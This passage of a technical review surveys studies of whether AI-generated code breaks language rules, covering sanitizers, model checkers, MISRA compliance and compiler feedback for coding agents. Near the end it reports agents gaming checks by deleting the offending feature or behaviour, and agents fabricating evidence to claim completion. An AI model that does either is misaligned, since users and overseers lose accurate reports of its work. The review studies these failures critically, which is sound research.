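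The Cangjie experiment supports the same conclusion, because GPT-5 broke more of the rules in its prompt when the prompt also contained Python code. Other evidence is weaker because someone gave the model a hint. ChatGPT worked out the C90 result only after Jones mentioned the relevant rule. Similarly, in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), models broke rules of the MISRA C++ coding standard despite explicit instructions. They could correct and explain a violation once the researchers had pointed it out, so the main difficulty may have been finding it.

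A model can also follow a rule it can't state. Cipollone and colleagues asked models to list all of a function's arguments in a given version and, separately, to write a call to a named function. The models made more mistakes in the lists, where typically 6% to 14% of the arguments belonged to a different version. A call usually needs only a few arguments, and a model can leave out any it is unsure of. Tests that ask a model to recite the rules may therefore underestimate how well it writes code.

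None of these studies measures how often a model correctly states a rule of the language itself but then breaks it when writing code. A direct test would ask a model about many individual rules, then give it programming tasks that depend on each rule without mentioning it.

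## Checks on programs that compile: undefined behaviour and coding standards

Compilers do not detect most undefined behaviour in C and C++ programs, so researchers use tools that monitor a program as it runs, search for inputs that would make it go wrong, or scan its source code for suspicious patterns. These tools' results differ widely. In a 2026 study of C++ programs from three open models, run-time checks flagged 9% of the programs that compiled, while a tool that searches for dangerous inputs flagged 57% of those it could analyse. Part of the gap probably arises because the second tool considers inputs that the programs would never receive.

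### What each tool can detect

| Tool | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers (ASan and UBSan) | Signed overflow, bad indexes and use of freed memory, in code that runs | Anything the test inputs don't trigger; most uses of uninitialised variables |
| Valgrind | Uninitialised values, bad accesses to allocated memory, memory leaks | Anything the test inputs don't trigger; signed overflow; most bad indexes into local arrays |
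| Bounded model checkers | Violations on inputs that nobody tested | Errors beyond a fixed number of loop repetitions; programs too complex to analyse |
| Static analysers | Suspicious patterns anywhere in the source code | Many errors that depend on particular values |

Sanitizers are checks that a compiler adds to a program while building it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) adds instructions to a sum such as `x + y` that report an error if the result doesn't fit in its type. AddressSanitizer (ASan) puts forbidden zones around arrays and blocks of allocated memory and reports any access to them. It doesn't report an access that jumps over a zone and lands in another valid object.

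Valgrind needs no special build. It runs the compiled program and records which bytes of memory the program may use and which have received a value. It can't detect signed overflow because ordinary processors add signed and unsigned integers with the same instruction.

A bounded model checker analyses a program without running it. It builds a logical formula that has a solution only if some input makes the program break a rule, then passes the formula to a solver. To keep the formula finite, it follows each loop for a fixed number of repetitions.

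This fragment shows how the tools differ:

```c
int seats[5] = {0}, n;
if (scanf("%d", &n) == 1) {
  seats[n] = 1;
}
```

If the tests enter only numbers from 0 to 4, neither the sanitizers nor Valgrind will report anything. If a test enters 5, ASan and UBSan both report the bad index. Valgrind usually doesn't, because `seats` is a local array and Valgrind tracks the boundaries only of separately allocated blocks. A bounded model checker can find the value 5 without any tests. A static analyser may warn, depending on what it assumes about the user's input.

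Static analysers also warn about valid code. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) uses the analyser CodeQL to look for functions such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. But `strcpy` belongs to the C standard library, and a program that checks the length first can call it without breaking any rule.

Disagreements over UBSan reports are sometimes about what counts as an error. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026), an experiment with ordinary Linux desktop software, includes "harmless undefined behavior instances" among sanitizers' false positives. A developer may reasonably ignore these instances, but they still break the language's rules, so a study of conformance should count them.

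### The same mistake in C, Java and Rust

Whether a run-time mistake breaks the language's rules depends on the language:

| Mistake | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index out of range | Undefined behaviour | Exception | Panic |
| Overflow of a signed integer | Undefined behaviour | Result wraps around | Panic in debug builds; wraps around in release builds by default |
| Integer division by zero | Undefined behaviour | Exception | Panic |
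| Reading a local variable before it has a value | Usually undefined behaviour | Compile error | Compile error |

A panic is a controlled stop with an error message. "Wraps around" means that adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, gives the smallest, −2,147,483,648. C++ treats all four mistakes much as C does.

Nogueira and colleagues give a Java example in which a model forgot about small values of a loop counter. In a simpler form:

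```java
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
  ways[i] = ways[i - 1] + ways[i - 2];
}
```

When `i` is 1, the loop reads `ways[-1]`. Java immediately throws an exception, as its specification requires, so the program's behaviour is fully defined despite the bug. The same loop in C would compile and could read whatever lies in memory before the array. If that happens to be zero, the program may give the right answer and pass its tests despite having undefined behaviour. Only the C version breaks its language's rules, but the mistake is much easier to notice in Java.

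### Run-time errors in the contest programs

This difference in visibility has a large effect on the run-time results of Nogueira and colleagues. Besides the compile errors, they classified the errors of contest programs that compiled but crashed during testing. These are the main categories for the plain prompt, with each one's share of the errors recorded in that language:

| Category | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
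|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric overflow | 62 (3.8%) | 145 (4.9%) | 220 (5.4%) | 2,508 (44.0%) |
| Out-of-range access | 970 (60.0%) | 1,510 (51.1%) | 1,845 (45.5%) | 1,603 (28.1%) |
| Out of memory | 173 (10.7%) | 946 (32.0%) | 62 (1.5%) | 30 (0.5%) |
| Wrong handling of input | 69 (4.3%) | 36 (1.2%) | 1,045 (25.8%) | 1,264 (22.2%) |
| Endless recursion | 130 (8.0%) | 35 (1.2%) | 580 (14.3%) | 166 (2.9%) |
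| All run-time errors | 1,616 | 2,955 | 4,051 | 5,700 |

Rust had about 40 times as many recorded overflow errors as C++. The models had the same problems to solve in both languages, so they probably did not make the mistake 40 times as often in Rust. As the researchers point out, Rust's debug mode catches overflows, whereas in the other three languages an overflow is counted only if it later causes a crash.

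The Rust figure still can't be used to estimate hidden undefined behaviour in C, because Rust also checks unsigned integers for overflow. In a Rust debug build, `items.len() - 1` panics if the list is empty. In C, subtracting 1 from an unsigned length of zero wraps around to a very large number, as the C standard requires. Some of the 2,508 Rust errors would therefore be well-defined in C, though probably still bugs.

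Overflow errors also lower the other shares in the Rust column. Out-of-range accesses make up 28% of Rust's errors, but without the overflow errors they would make up 50%, similar to the other languages. Rust had more out-of-range accesses than C++ by count, even though fewer Rust programs compiled. Rust checks array indexes as a program runs, while a C++ program may keep running after a bad index if the memory it reaches belongs to the same program.

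Input errors follow the same pattern. C's `scanf` and C++'s `cin` skip whitespace, including line breaks, so a program written for the wrong input format tends to read wrong values and print a wrong answer. Java and Rust programs with the same mistake more often stop with an error.

The categories are less reliable than those for compile errors. Two experts who labelled a sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.62), and the automatic classifier matched their final labels for 81% to 91% of programs, depending on the language. The classifier tended to attribute segmentation faults in C and C++ to an out-of-range index, although a segmentation fault shows only that a program tried to access memory in a way that isn't allowed. In the C++ sample, 22% of its "out-of-range" labels were wrong. Endless recursion also causes segmentation faults in C and C++, whereas Java has a specific error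 for it. This may partly explain why Java has so many recursion errors, which Nogueira and colleagues attribute to Java's smaller default limit on nested calls.

The totals for C and C++ are also hard to explain. The whole corpus contains 5,605 C++ programs with run-time errors, so the step-by-step prompt would have to account for about 4,000 of them, more than twice as many as the plain prompt. The same jump appears in C but not in Java or Rust, and the researchers don't comment on it.

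In Java, the only language with a breakdown by model, gpt-oss-120b again did best. It had 132 run-time errors in 8,255 programs, compared with 345 for GPT-4.1-mini and 924 for Qwen2.5 14B. None of the 132 was an overflow, but most overflows in Java don't cause a run-time error.

### What sanitizers find in generated C++

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) used sanitizers to detect these hidden errors. They had Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B write C++ programs for 851 contest problems, and collected human solutions to the same problems, for a total of 7,223 generated and 1,695 human programs. They compiled each program with ASan and UBSan and ran it on the problem's public tests.

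The sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human-written ones. Both rates are too low because 291 problems had no public tests, so their programs never ran. Among programs that ran at least one test, the rates were 15.5% and 4.3%.

Signed overflow was the most common violation in generated code. Together with a few invalid bit shifts, it affected about 5% of compiled programs, compared with 0.7% of human-written ones. In the corpus of Nogueira and colleagues, only about one compiled C++ program in 1,000 had a recorded overflow error. This is probably because UBSan reports an overflow when it happens, while the earlier study could record one only after a crash. The Rust results support this explanation, since Rust's built-in checks stopped about 5% of the programs that compiled. The two studies also used different models and problems, but that is unlikely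 to explain such a large difference.

Writing past the end of allocated memory was the second most common violation in generated code, at 2.4%, compared with 0.2% in human code. Human programs did worse in one major category, out-of-range reads, at 1.2% compared with 0.8% in generated code.

The comparison gives human programmers an advantage, because the study used only human solutions that a contest site had already accepted, whereas the models' programs were first attempts. In the study's tests, 75% of the human programs and 19% of the generated ones passed every test. Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for the share of tests that each program passed and still found that the odds of a violation were about twice as high for generated code (odds ratio 2.15, 95% interval 1.52 to 3.03).

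Of the 614 generated programs that the sanitizers flagged, 600 also failed at least one test, so a programmer who discarded every failing program would also discard nearly all the flagged ones. The other 14 are more worrying, because ordinary tests did not reveal a problem. They made up 1.8% of the 764 generated programs that passed every test. Among the 748 human programs that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged 27 (3.6%).

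Each model wrote three programs per problem, and the share flagged varied by less than two percentage points between the three sets. On a sample of problems, the share fell from 16.8% to 12.9% when the prompt included two clean human solutions, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The study also contains a more direct finding about conformance. One of its tools couldn't read programs that include `<bits/stdc++.h>`, a GCC header that isn't part of the C++ standard, so the researchers counted them. The header appeared in 59% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs, 19% of Llama's and none of Gemma's. Overall, about 27% of generated programs included it, making it nearly three times as common as the violations that the sanitizers caught. Human contestants used it in 84% of their programs, and the models may have learned to use it from them.

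All three models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and contest programs rarely manage memory by hand. *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, concludes that models do poorly on tasks that work directly with memory and that existing C benchmarks understate the difficulty.

The best evidence on newer models comes from security tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared 32 models from seven families, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 119 tasks in five languages. Newer models wrote safer code overall, but every family still produced programs that worked but failed a security test. The newest proprietary models also got worse on memory and integer weaknesses, the areas most closely related to undefined behaviour. These tests don't measure conformance, though, because a program can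 fail one without breaking any rule of its language. One example is log injection, another persistent weakness in the study, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records.

### Why model checkers flag so many programs

Model checkers produce much higher figures. In the largest early study, *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), nine models wrote 331,000 C programs that compiled. The model checker ESBMC flagged at least 62% of them. An earlier version of the study, which used only GPT-3.5, found 51%.

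One of their examples shows how a simple program can fail this test. They asked GPT-4 for a program that adds two numbers, and its central lines were essentially these:

```c
scanf("%d", &number1);
scanf("%d", &number2);
sum = number1 + number2;
```

ESBMC reported three problems. The first is that the sum can overflow, which is correct, since a user can type 2147483647 and 1. The other two are buffer overflows in the calls to `scanf`. That label is misleading, because `%d` writes one integer into a variable that has room for one. The calls do have a different flaw, because the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined if the user types a number too large for an `int`.

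The researchers then asked GPT-4 to avoid integer overflow, and they report that it failed. But the condition they print, which includes `number2 > INT_MAX - number1` for positive numbers, is a standard way to detect overflow and would work if the program checked it before the addition.

The study that reported the 62% figure had no human-written programs for comparison. Mahmud and colleagues later ran ESBMC on their human-written and generated C++ programs. Among the programs for which it reached a verdict, it flagged 60% of the human-written ones and 57% of the generated ones. A high rate is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to language models.

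One reason for the high rates is that ESBMC assumes a user can enter anything, even if the contest problem limits the input. Mahmud and colleagues present a program by Gemma as an example of an error that only ESBMC found. Shortened, it looks like this:

```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d) { /* ... */ }
```

ESBMC raised a false alarm that `n - 1` could overflow if `n` is the smallest possible integer, about minus two billion. `n` is the number of elements, so the problem's inputs would never make it negative. Even if somebody typed a negative number that large, the real program would fail on the third line, which creates a list of that size, before reaching the subtraction.

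ESBMC also misses real errors. Another of Gemma's programs counts the steps of a calculation in an `int`, and the count overflows on large inputs, where the calculation takes more than two billion steps. UBSan caught the overflow in three of eight tests. ESBMC checked only the first ten iterations of each loop and reported success.

The two methods flagged mostly different programs. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. Both flagged only 120, fewer than the 170 or so expected if they had flagged programs independently. Much of the disagreement arises because ESBMC ran out of time or couldn't process the program. But even among the programs it could decide, ESBMC flagged 55% of those in which a sanitizer had confirmed a violation, compared with 59% overall. With these settings, an ESBMC warning was almost useless for predicting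 whether a program would break a rule on its tests.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested 3,500 pieces of code from seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using an analysis tool from Cobalt AI, the company they founded. The tool found a vulnerability in 55.8% of them, a similarly high figure. That total includes weak password protection and unsafe database queries, which can occur in valid programs.

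Their main example in C is closer to undefined behaviour:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If the result of the multiplication exceeds the largest value a size can hold, the program receives too little memory and may later write past the end of it. The multiplication is defined, because sizes are unsigned and wrap around, so the violation occurs only when the program uses memory outside the allocation.

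The tool checked for such overflows using 32-bit arithmetic. The paper gives *n* = 2<sup>30</sup> + 1 as an example of a dangerous value, because four times *n* wraps around to 4 on a 32-bit machine. On a 64-bit machine, the result is 4,294,967,300 bytes, which is large but correct. Many of the "formally proven" cases may therefore be harmless on the machines where most programs run.

Blain and Noiseux also found that six established analysers missed 88 of 90 cases their tool had proved, and they regard this as a serious gap. Some of these omissions may be justified, however, if an analyser assumes 64-bit sizes or if nothing indicates that *n* can be so large.

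### Leaks and hangs

Some serious defects break no language rule. *The Reliability Gap* (Jarrin, Antonie and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested 1,195 C programs of the kind that students learn from, written by four models: gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The tasks covered pointers, dynamic memory and data structures, in order of difficulty. Most programs compiled, but run-time checks often found memory leaks and programs that never finished.

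A leak occurs when a program loses track of memory that it has requested:

```c
char *line = malloc(100);
line = malloc(200);
```

After the second line, nothing points to the first block, so the program can never free it. Valgrind reports such memory as "definitely lost", the term Jarrin and colleagues use. A server that leaks memory with every request will eventually fail. But the C standard doesn't require a program to free its memory, so this code conforms.

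A program that waits forever for input also conforms. An endless loop can cause undefined behaviour, however, because C and C++ let compilers assume that certain loops with no observable effects will end. In general, counts of leaks and hangs measure reliability rather than conformance.

Jarrin and colleagues also found fewer static errors per unit of code from the two models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model is active for each token. The study had only two models of each design, and both mixture-of-experts models are larger than the other two, so it is impossible to tell whether the design caused the difference.

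### MISRA: rules beyond the language

Many companies require software in cars, aircraft and medical devices to do more than conform to the language specification. The MISRA rules, which began in the British motor industry, forbid or discourage parts of C and C++ that are easy to misuse. Under MISRA C:2012, programmers must always follow mandatory rules, may break required rules only with a written justification, and should normally follow advisory rules.

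MISRA C++:2008 forbids some harmless code. The loop `for (std::size_t i = 0; i < length; ++i)` is valid C++ and always starts from zero, but it breaks a MISRA rule because `0` is signed and `i` is unsigned, so the programmer should write `0U`.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums, numbers that reveal whether data has changed in transit. Umer asked for code that was "100% compliant" with the MISRA C++ standard. PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analyser, found violations in all five programs: 13 in DeepSeek's, 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Microsoft Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's. The largest group, 44 of the 155 violations, was conversions from signed to unsigned numbers, as in the loop above.

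The ranking means little because each chatbot wrote only one program, and the programs used different checksums. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but didn't compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line listing eight bytes of test data, so a shorter list would have improved its score.

When Umer pointed out a single violation, each chatbot could fix it, but the fixes were not always sensible. Meta AI's program calculated a checksum called `crc8` and never used it, which breaks a rule against unused values. Meta AI fixed this by ending the program with `return crc8;`. This uses the value, but operating systems treat any nonzero result as a sign that the program failed.

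In a harder test, Umer named a rule and asked each chatbot to find and fix every violation of it in its own program. The results for three rules were:

| Chatbot | Signed-to-unsigned conversions | Missing `const` | Uncast bit shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 of 8 | None to fix | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini | 5 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
| Meta AI | 4 of 21 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
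| Microsoft Copilot | None to fix | 1 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

Altogether, the chatbots identified 45 of the 79 violations and fixed 42 of those 45, so the main difficulty was finding them. These were 2025 models, and the best of them, ChatGPT, missed no violations.

*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a report from Middle East Technical University, describes a similar test run in December 2025 with MISRA C:2012, newer models and more precise prompts. Six systems wrote three programs for each of two tasks. The easier was CRC16, a common checksum. The harder was COBS, which removes all zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark its end. For example, COBS turns the bytes `11 22 00 33` into `03 11 22 02 33`, where `03` and `02` each give the distance to the next removed zero or the end of the message.

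| System | Violations per CRC16 program | Violations per COBS program | Working COBS programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3 of 3, after one compile error |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Gemini's three CRC16 programs had one violation between them, so at least two had none. On the COBS task, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote a decoder that the prompt hadn't requested, and the extra code gave them more chances to break rules.

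Öztop suggests that Claude may follow coding rules at the expense of correct logic, because it had the fewest violations on the COBS task but produced working code only once. The evidence is thin, since it rests on two failed programs. On the CRC16 task, Claude had the most violations, yet all its programs worked. Among the other five systems, cleaner code did not tend to fail more often.

Even the two failures are debatable. Öztop counted them as broken because they added extra zeros to the output, and the test required an output without zeros. But the prompt named zero as the delimiter, and COBS messages normally end with a zero, so the extra zeros may be end markers rather than mistakes. Either way, a low violation count doesn't show that a program works.

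Gemini's COBS code failed to compile because it used `bool` without including the header that defines it. This is a conformance problem only in editions of C before C23. C23 made `bool` a keyword, so GCC 15 would accept the same line by default.

Most of the MISRA violations were matters of style. In the COBS programs, 68 of 132 came from a rule that a function should have only one exit. Models broke it with checks such as this one:

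```c
if (length > capacity) {
  return 0;
}
```

Many C programmers consider an early return good practice, and the MISRA rule against it is only advisory. Another 17 violations concerned variables declared in a wider scope than necessary. Only three involved pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid address, which is undefined behaviour in C.

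## Experiments with compiler feedback, and what survives in real projects

In Umer's MISRA test, the chatbots fixed 42 of the 45 violations they had found but overlooked many others. A compiler reports the errors it detects, so the model doesn't have to find them itself, and a coding agent can try to fix them before the user sees any code. In experiments, compiler feedback removes most compile errors if the model is capable enough and the agent runs the compiler. In real projects, a failed build is seldom the main reason maintainers reject agents' work, but the published studies don't show how many builds failed because the code broke a rule of the language.

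### Sixteen models with access to GCC

In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi tested the effect of giving models a compiler but no other tools. They took 699 tasks from RosettaCode, a website that collects solutions to the same problems in many languages, and asked 16 models for C programs. In one run, each model had a single attempt per task. In the other, whenever a program failed to compile with GCC, the model received its code and the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts in total.

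Without feedback, 2.9% to 92.0% of a model's programs compiled. With feedback, the range was 12.7% to 99.9%. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts with GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.3% | 98.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.3% | 97.7% |
| Code Llama 7B | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.0% | 97.4% |
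| SmolLM 2 135M | 2.9% | 12.7% |

Strong models needed very little help, but an error message is useful only to a model that can work out what to change. In the run with feedback, Llama 3.3 failed 43 tasks at first and repaired 40 of them on the second attempt. Gemma 3 1B failed 458 and repaired only 26 in four more attempts.

The comparison somewhat favours feedback, because the models had five attempts with the compiler and only one without it. Some programs would have compiled on a second attempt even without the compiler's messages. Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest allowing five attempts in both conditions.

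They also compared the kinds of errors, but only on the tasks where feedback had helped many models. Failed programs on these tasks fell from 948 to 334. Undefined references fell by 87%, syntax errors by 75%, answers without code by 67%, programs in the wrong language by 44%, and answers that mixed code with explanatory text by 36%. The reductions would probably be smaller across all 699 tasks. The researchers suggest that feedback works best when the message makes clear what to change. This is plausible, since GCC has no specific error message for code written in another language, such as Python.

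About two thirds of the undefined references came from a missing `main`, the function where a C program starts. A file without `main` can still be valid C, but GCC can't build a runnable program from it. For example, one RosettaCode task is to write a function that returns a number's prime factors, and a model that writes only that function has completed the task. The number of models whose program compiled on this task rose from 4 of 16 without feedback to 13 with it. Missing `main` functions could explain part of that increase.

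### Why Qwen 3 4B improved so much

Qwen 3 4B gained 79 percentage points, far more than any other model. The most likely reason is that the test software often couldn't find the program in the model's first answer.

The software looked for the first block of code between triple backticks, the marks chatbots use to set code apart from text. If it found none, it sent the whole answer to GCC. The first prompt asked for code without a description but didn't mention such a block, whereas the feedback prompt asked for one. A model's second attempt therefore benefited from a clearer instruction about format as well as the error message.

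Two measurements support this explanation. The first is CodeBERTScore, which estimates how closely an answer matches a reference solution in meaning. Its recall is high if the answer covers most of the reference, and its precision is low if the answer contains much unrelated material. Without feedback, Qwen 3 4B's answers tied for the highest recall among the 16 models (0.780) but had nearly the lowest precision (0.646). A correct program surrounded by pages of other text would produce this pattern.

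The second is how much the model changed its output between attempts. Qwen 3 4B changed an average of 338 lines between its first and second attempts, compared with 8 for Llama 3.3. Fixing a small error such as a missing semicolon would not require changing that many lines. Qwen 3 models can write out long reasoning before they answer, so much of the first output may have been reasoning rather than C.

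Kjellberg and colleagues don't break down the errors by model, so this is an inference. The larger Qwen 3 30B shows the same pattern and gained 33 points. The other 14 models gained 5 to 31 points, which is a better guide to how much the compiler's messages helped.

### Repaired programs often still fail their tests

To see whether the programs also worked, the researchers read every model's answers to three tasks: listing the files in a directory and simulating two probability puzzles. Adding up their ratings gives these totals:

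| Rating | One attempt | With GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

With access to GCC, the number of incorrect programs fell by 12, but the number of correct ones rose by only four. The fall was almost inevitable, because every program that failed to compile counted as incorrect. Three tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but there is little sign that the compiler did more than help programs compile.

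Nogueira and colleagues have much more data on repairs. Their models could revise a failed contest program up to twice, and the researchers recorded what happened to each type of compile error. They count an error as "fixed" only if the new program passes every test, and as "partially fixed" if the error is gone but a test still fails. By this definition, the models fixed just 12.4% of missing imports, although adding an import takes one line. Combining the two categories shows how often the error itself disappeared:

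| Error in the program | Error disappeared | Program passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing public class (Java) | 97.8% | 14.1% |
| Undeclared function | 86.3% | 7.9% |
| Missing import or `#include` | 80.4% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 76.3% | 5.3% |
| Ownership or lifetime (Rust) | 66.4% | 12.9% |
| Mismatched types | 66.3% | 7.8% |

The second column weakens Nogueira and colleagues' argument that undeclared variables are harder to fix than missing imports because the model must understand how the rest of the program uses the variable. The two errors disappeared almost equally often, and the larger difference was in whether the whole program then worked. Undeclared variables are more common on harder problems, where a program is more likely to have other faults. Type mismatches do seem harder to remove, since a third of them survived.

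The second column still overstates how many programs compiled, because one error can replace another. For example, adding a missing import may let the compiler check a function call and find that its arguments have the wrong types. In PROBE, two revisions lowered the average failure rate in Rust only from about 23% to 15%. Some of that 15% may be programs that compiled at first but stopped compiling when the model revised them to pass a test.

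Run-time errors were more persistent. Depending on the type of error, roughly 60% to 75% of the programs that had crashed still crashed or no longer compiled after feedback.

### Feedback before the program is finished

Compiler feedback ordinarily comes after the model has written the whole program. By then, the model may have built hundreds of lines on an early mistake. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues developed a method called generative compilation, which checks Rust code while the model is still writing it.

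Their example is the borrowing error in the Rust code that strips a header from a message. Suppose the model has written this much:

```rust
fn is_urgent(message: &mut String) -> bool {
    let label = &message[..8];
    message.drain(..8);
    let urgent = label.
```

The code already contains an error that no continuation can fix. An ordinary compiler would also report that the function is incomplete. Generative compilation uses four steps to distinguish the real error from errors that appear only because the code is unfinished.

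1. **Close the program.** A tool called a sealor keeps the finished lines, reduces the unfinished line to the part whose meaning is certain, and adds whatever is missing at the end:

```rust
fn is_urgent(message: &mut String) -> bool {
    let label = &message[..8];
    message.drain(..8);
    &label;
    hole_val()
}
```

The line `&label;` keeps a use of `label` after the deletion. `hole_val()` is a placeholder that can stand in for a value of any type, so it causes no type error of its own.

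2. **Compile it.** The ordinary Rust compiler reports that the program changes `message` while `label` is still in use.

3. **Map the message back.** The software moves the error markers to the matching places in the model's own code. The model never sees the placeholder.

4. **Restart.** The software interrupts the model and gives it the partial program and the message. The model can then correct the line that defines `label`.

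The method should never reject a partial program that could still become valid. The researchers proved this for a simplified version of Rust and used the same design for the full language, but without a complete proof. The tool must sometimes wait to report an error because later code could fix it. For example, if a program calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the model may define it further down, so the tool can't report an error until the file is complete.

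### Results for seven recent models

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of Rust tasks that often produce compile errors. Models either translated C libraries into Rust or wrote small command-line programs that needed a recently changed library function. The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least one compile error. "After" means ordinary feedback on finished code, and "during" means generative compilation, followed by ordinary feedback if errors remained.

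| Model | Translation: none | After | During | Changed library: none | After | During |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 46.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 65.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 14.0% | 10.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.8% | 38.6% | 11.0% | 58.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 60.5% | 17.1% | 15.4% | 80.0% | 45.0% | 16.7% |
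| Qwen 3.5 397B | 64.5% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 73.3% | 21.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 85.5% | 36.0% | 35.1% | 90.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

On average, ordinary feedback reduced the failure rate from 65.9% to 20.7%, and generative compilation reduced it further to 13.1%. The additional reduction was statistically significant in 9 of the 14 comparisons. Some of the differences involve only a few programs. For example, the percentages for the library task are consistent with 60 outputs per model, so Claude Opus 4.8's improvement from 6.7% to zero amounts to four programs.

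The first column for each task also gives first-attempt failure rates for strong 2026 models, which the contest benchmarks lack. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on about half of its first attempts. The earlier estimate of under 1% for short C++ and Java programs doesn't extend to Rust files that must fit an existing project or use an unfamiliar library.

Feedback also raised the share of programs that passed all tests, from an average of 26% across the 14 comparisons to 60% with ordinary feedback and 63% with generative compilation. This gain is much larger than in the C experiment. These models are more capable, and the main fault in their code may often have been a wrong type or an outdated function name. With generative compilation, 97% of Claude Opus 4.8's translations compiled, but only 62% passed their tests.

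Generative compilation typically reported an error three lines after it occurred, compared with 89 lines for a check at the end of the file. Its reports were also shorter, averaging 5.5 error messages instead of 13.8, because the model had less time to build on the mistake. It added an average of 135 seconds per output, compared with 233 for ordinary feedback.

### Agents that choose when to compile

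In both experiments, the software compiled every attempt, but a coding agent usually decides when to run the compiler and may never run it. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three open models (two versions of Nemotron 3, and Gemma 4 31B) that worked on existing C, C++ and TypeScript projects through the coding agent OpenCode.

Depending on the model, the agent introduced a compile error at some point in 24% to 37% of the attempts that produced a final change. Of the attempts with such an error, 30% to 74% still had a compile error at the end. Multiplying these ranges implies that between 7% and 27% of final changes didn't compile. In 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with an error, the agent never compiled the affected file after introducing an error.

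More than half of the successful repairs changed five lines or fewer, yet the average repair took between 1.5 and 3.5 minutes. Du and colleagues therefore built a system that compiles each edit while the model writes it and, after an error, restarts from a point shortly before the mistake. This raised the share of changes that compiled by up to 13%. The system temporarily allows some errors, because an agent that adds an argument to a function breaks existing calls to that function until it updates them.

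A study of newer models shows what happens when an agent has no compiler. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted violations of project rules in proposed changes to ten open-source projects and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to repair them. Wynter then checked 851 repairs that had removed the violations, compiling nearly all of them:

| Language | Repairs checked | Did not compile |
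|---|---|---|
| Rust | 263 | 34 (13%) |
| C++ | 305 | 16 (5%) |
| Python | 202 | 0 |
| Java | 51 | 0 |
| TypeScript | 30 | 0 |

The Python result is stronger than most because the check also looked for undefined names. In Rust, agents called functions that don't exist or broke the rules for sharing data between threads. Haiku, the smallest model, produced most of the failures, but nine of Fable's repairs in one project didn't compile either. Wynter's company sells the checker that the study evaluates, though the compile results come from standard tools.

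The same experiment shows how an agent can satisfy a checker without doing the job. Working alone, Fable removed the feature that contained the violation in 44 of 125 runs. Another 21 Python repairs kept the file but deleted the behaviour it was supposed to add. All of them compiled. Compiler feedback carries a similar risk, since deleting the offending code is often the quickest way to remove an error message.

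Agents that read compiler messages can usually fix the errors reported. *LH-Bench* (2026) examined 96 runs in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI turned visual designs into working web pages. The agents recovered from 30 of 33 syntax errors, 6 of 7 type errors and all 11 build errors, but from only 1 of 6 configuration errors. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs by command-line agents included an error of some kind. In 26% of failed runs, the agent used fabricated evidence to claim results or completion, so the compiler's output is stronger evidence than an agent's statement that the code compiles.

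### Build failures in real projects

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Many projects use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each pull request. The records of these pull requests and checks show how agents perform outside experiments, but a check can fail for many reasons.

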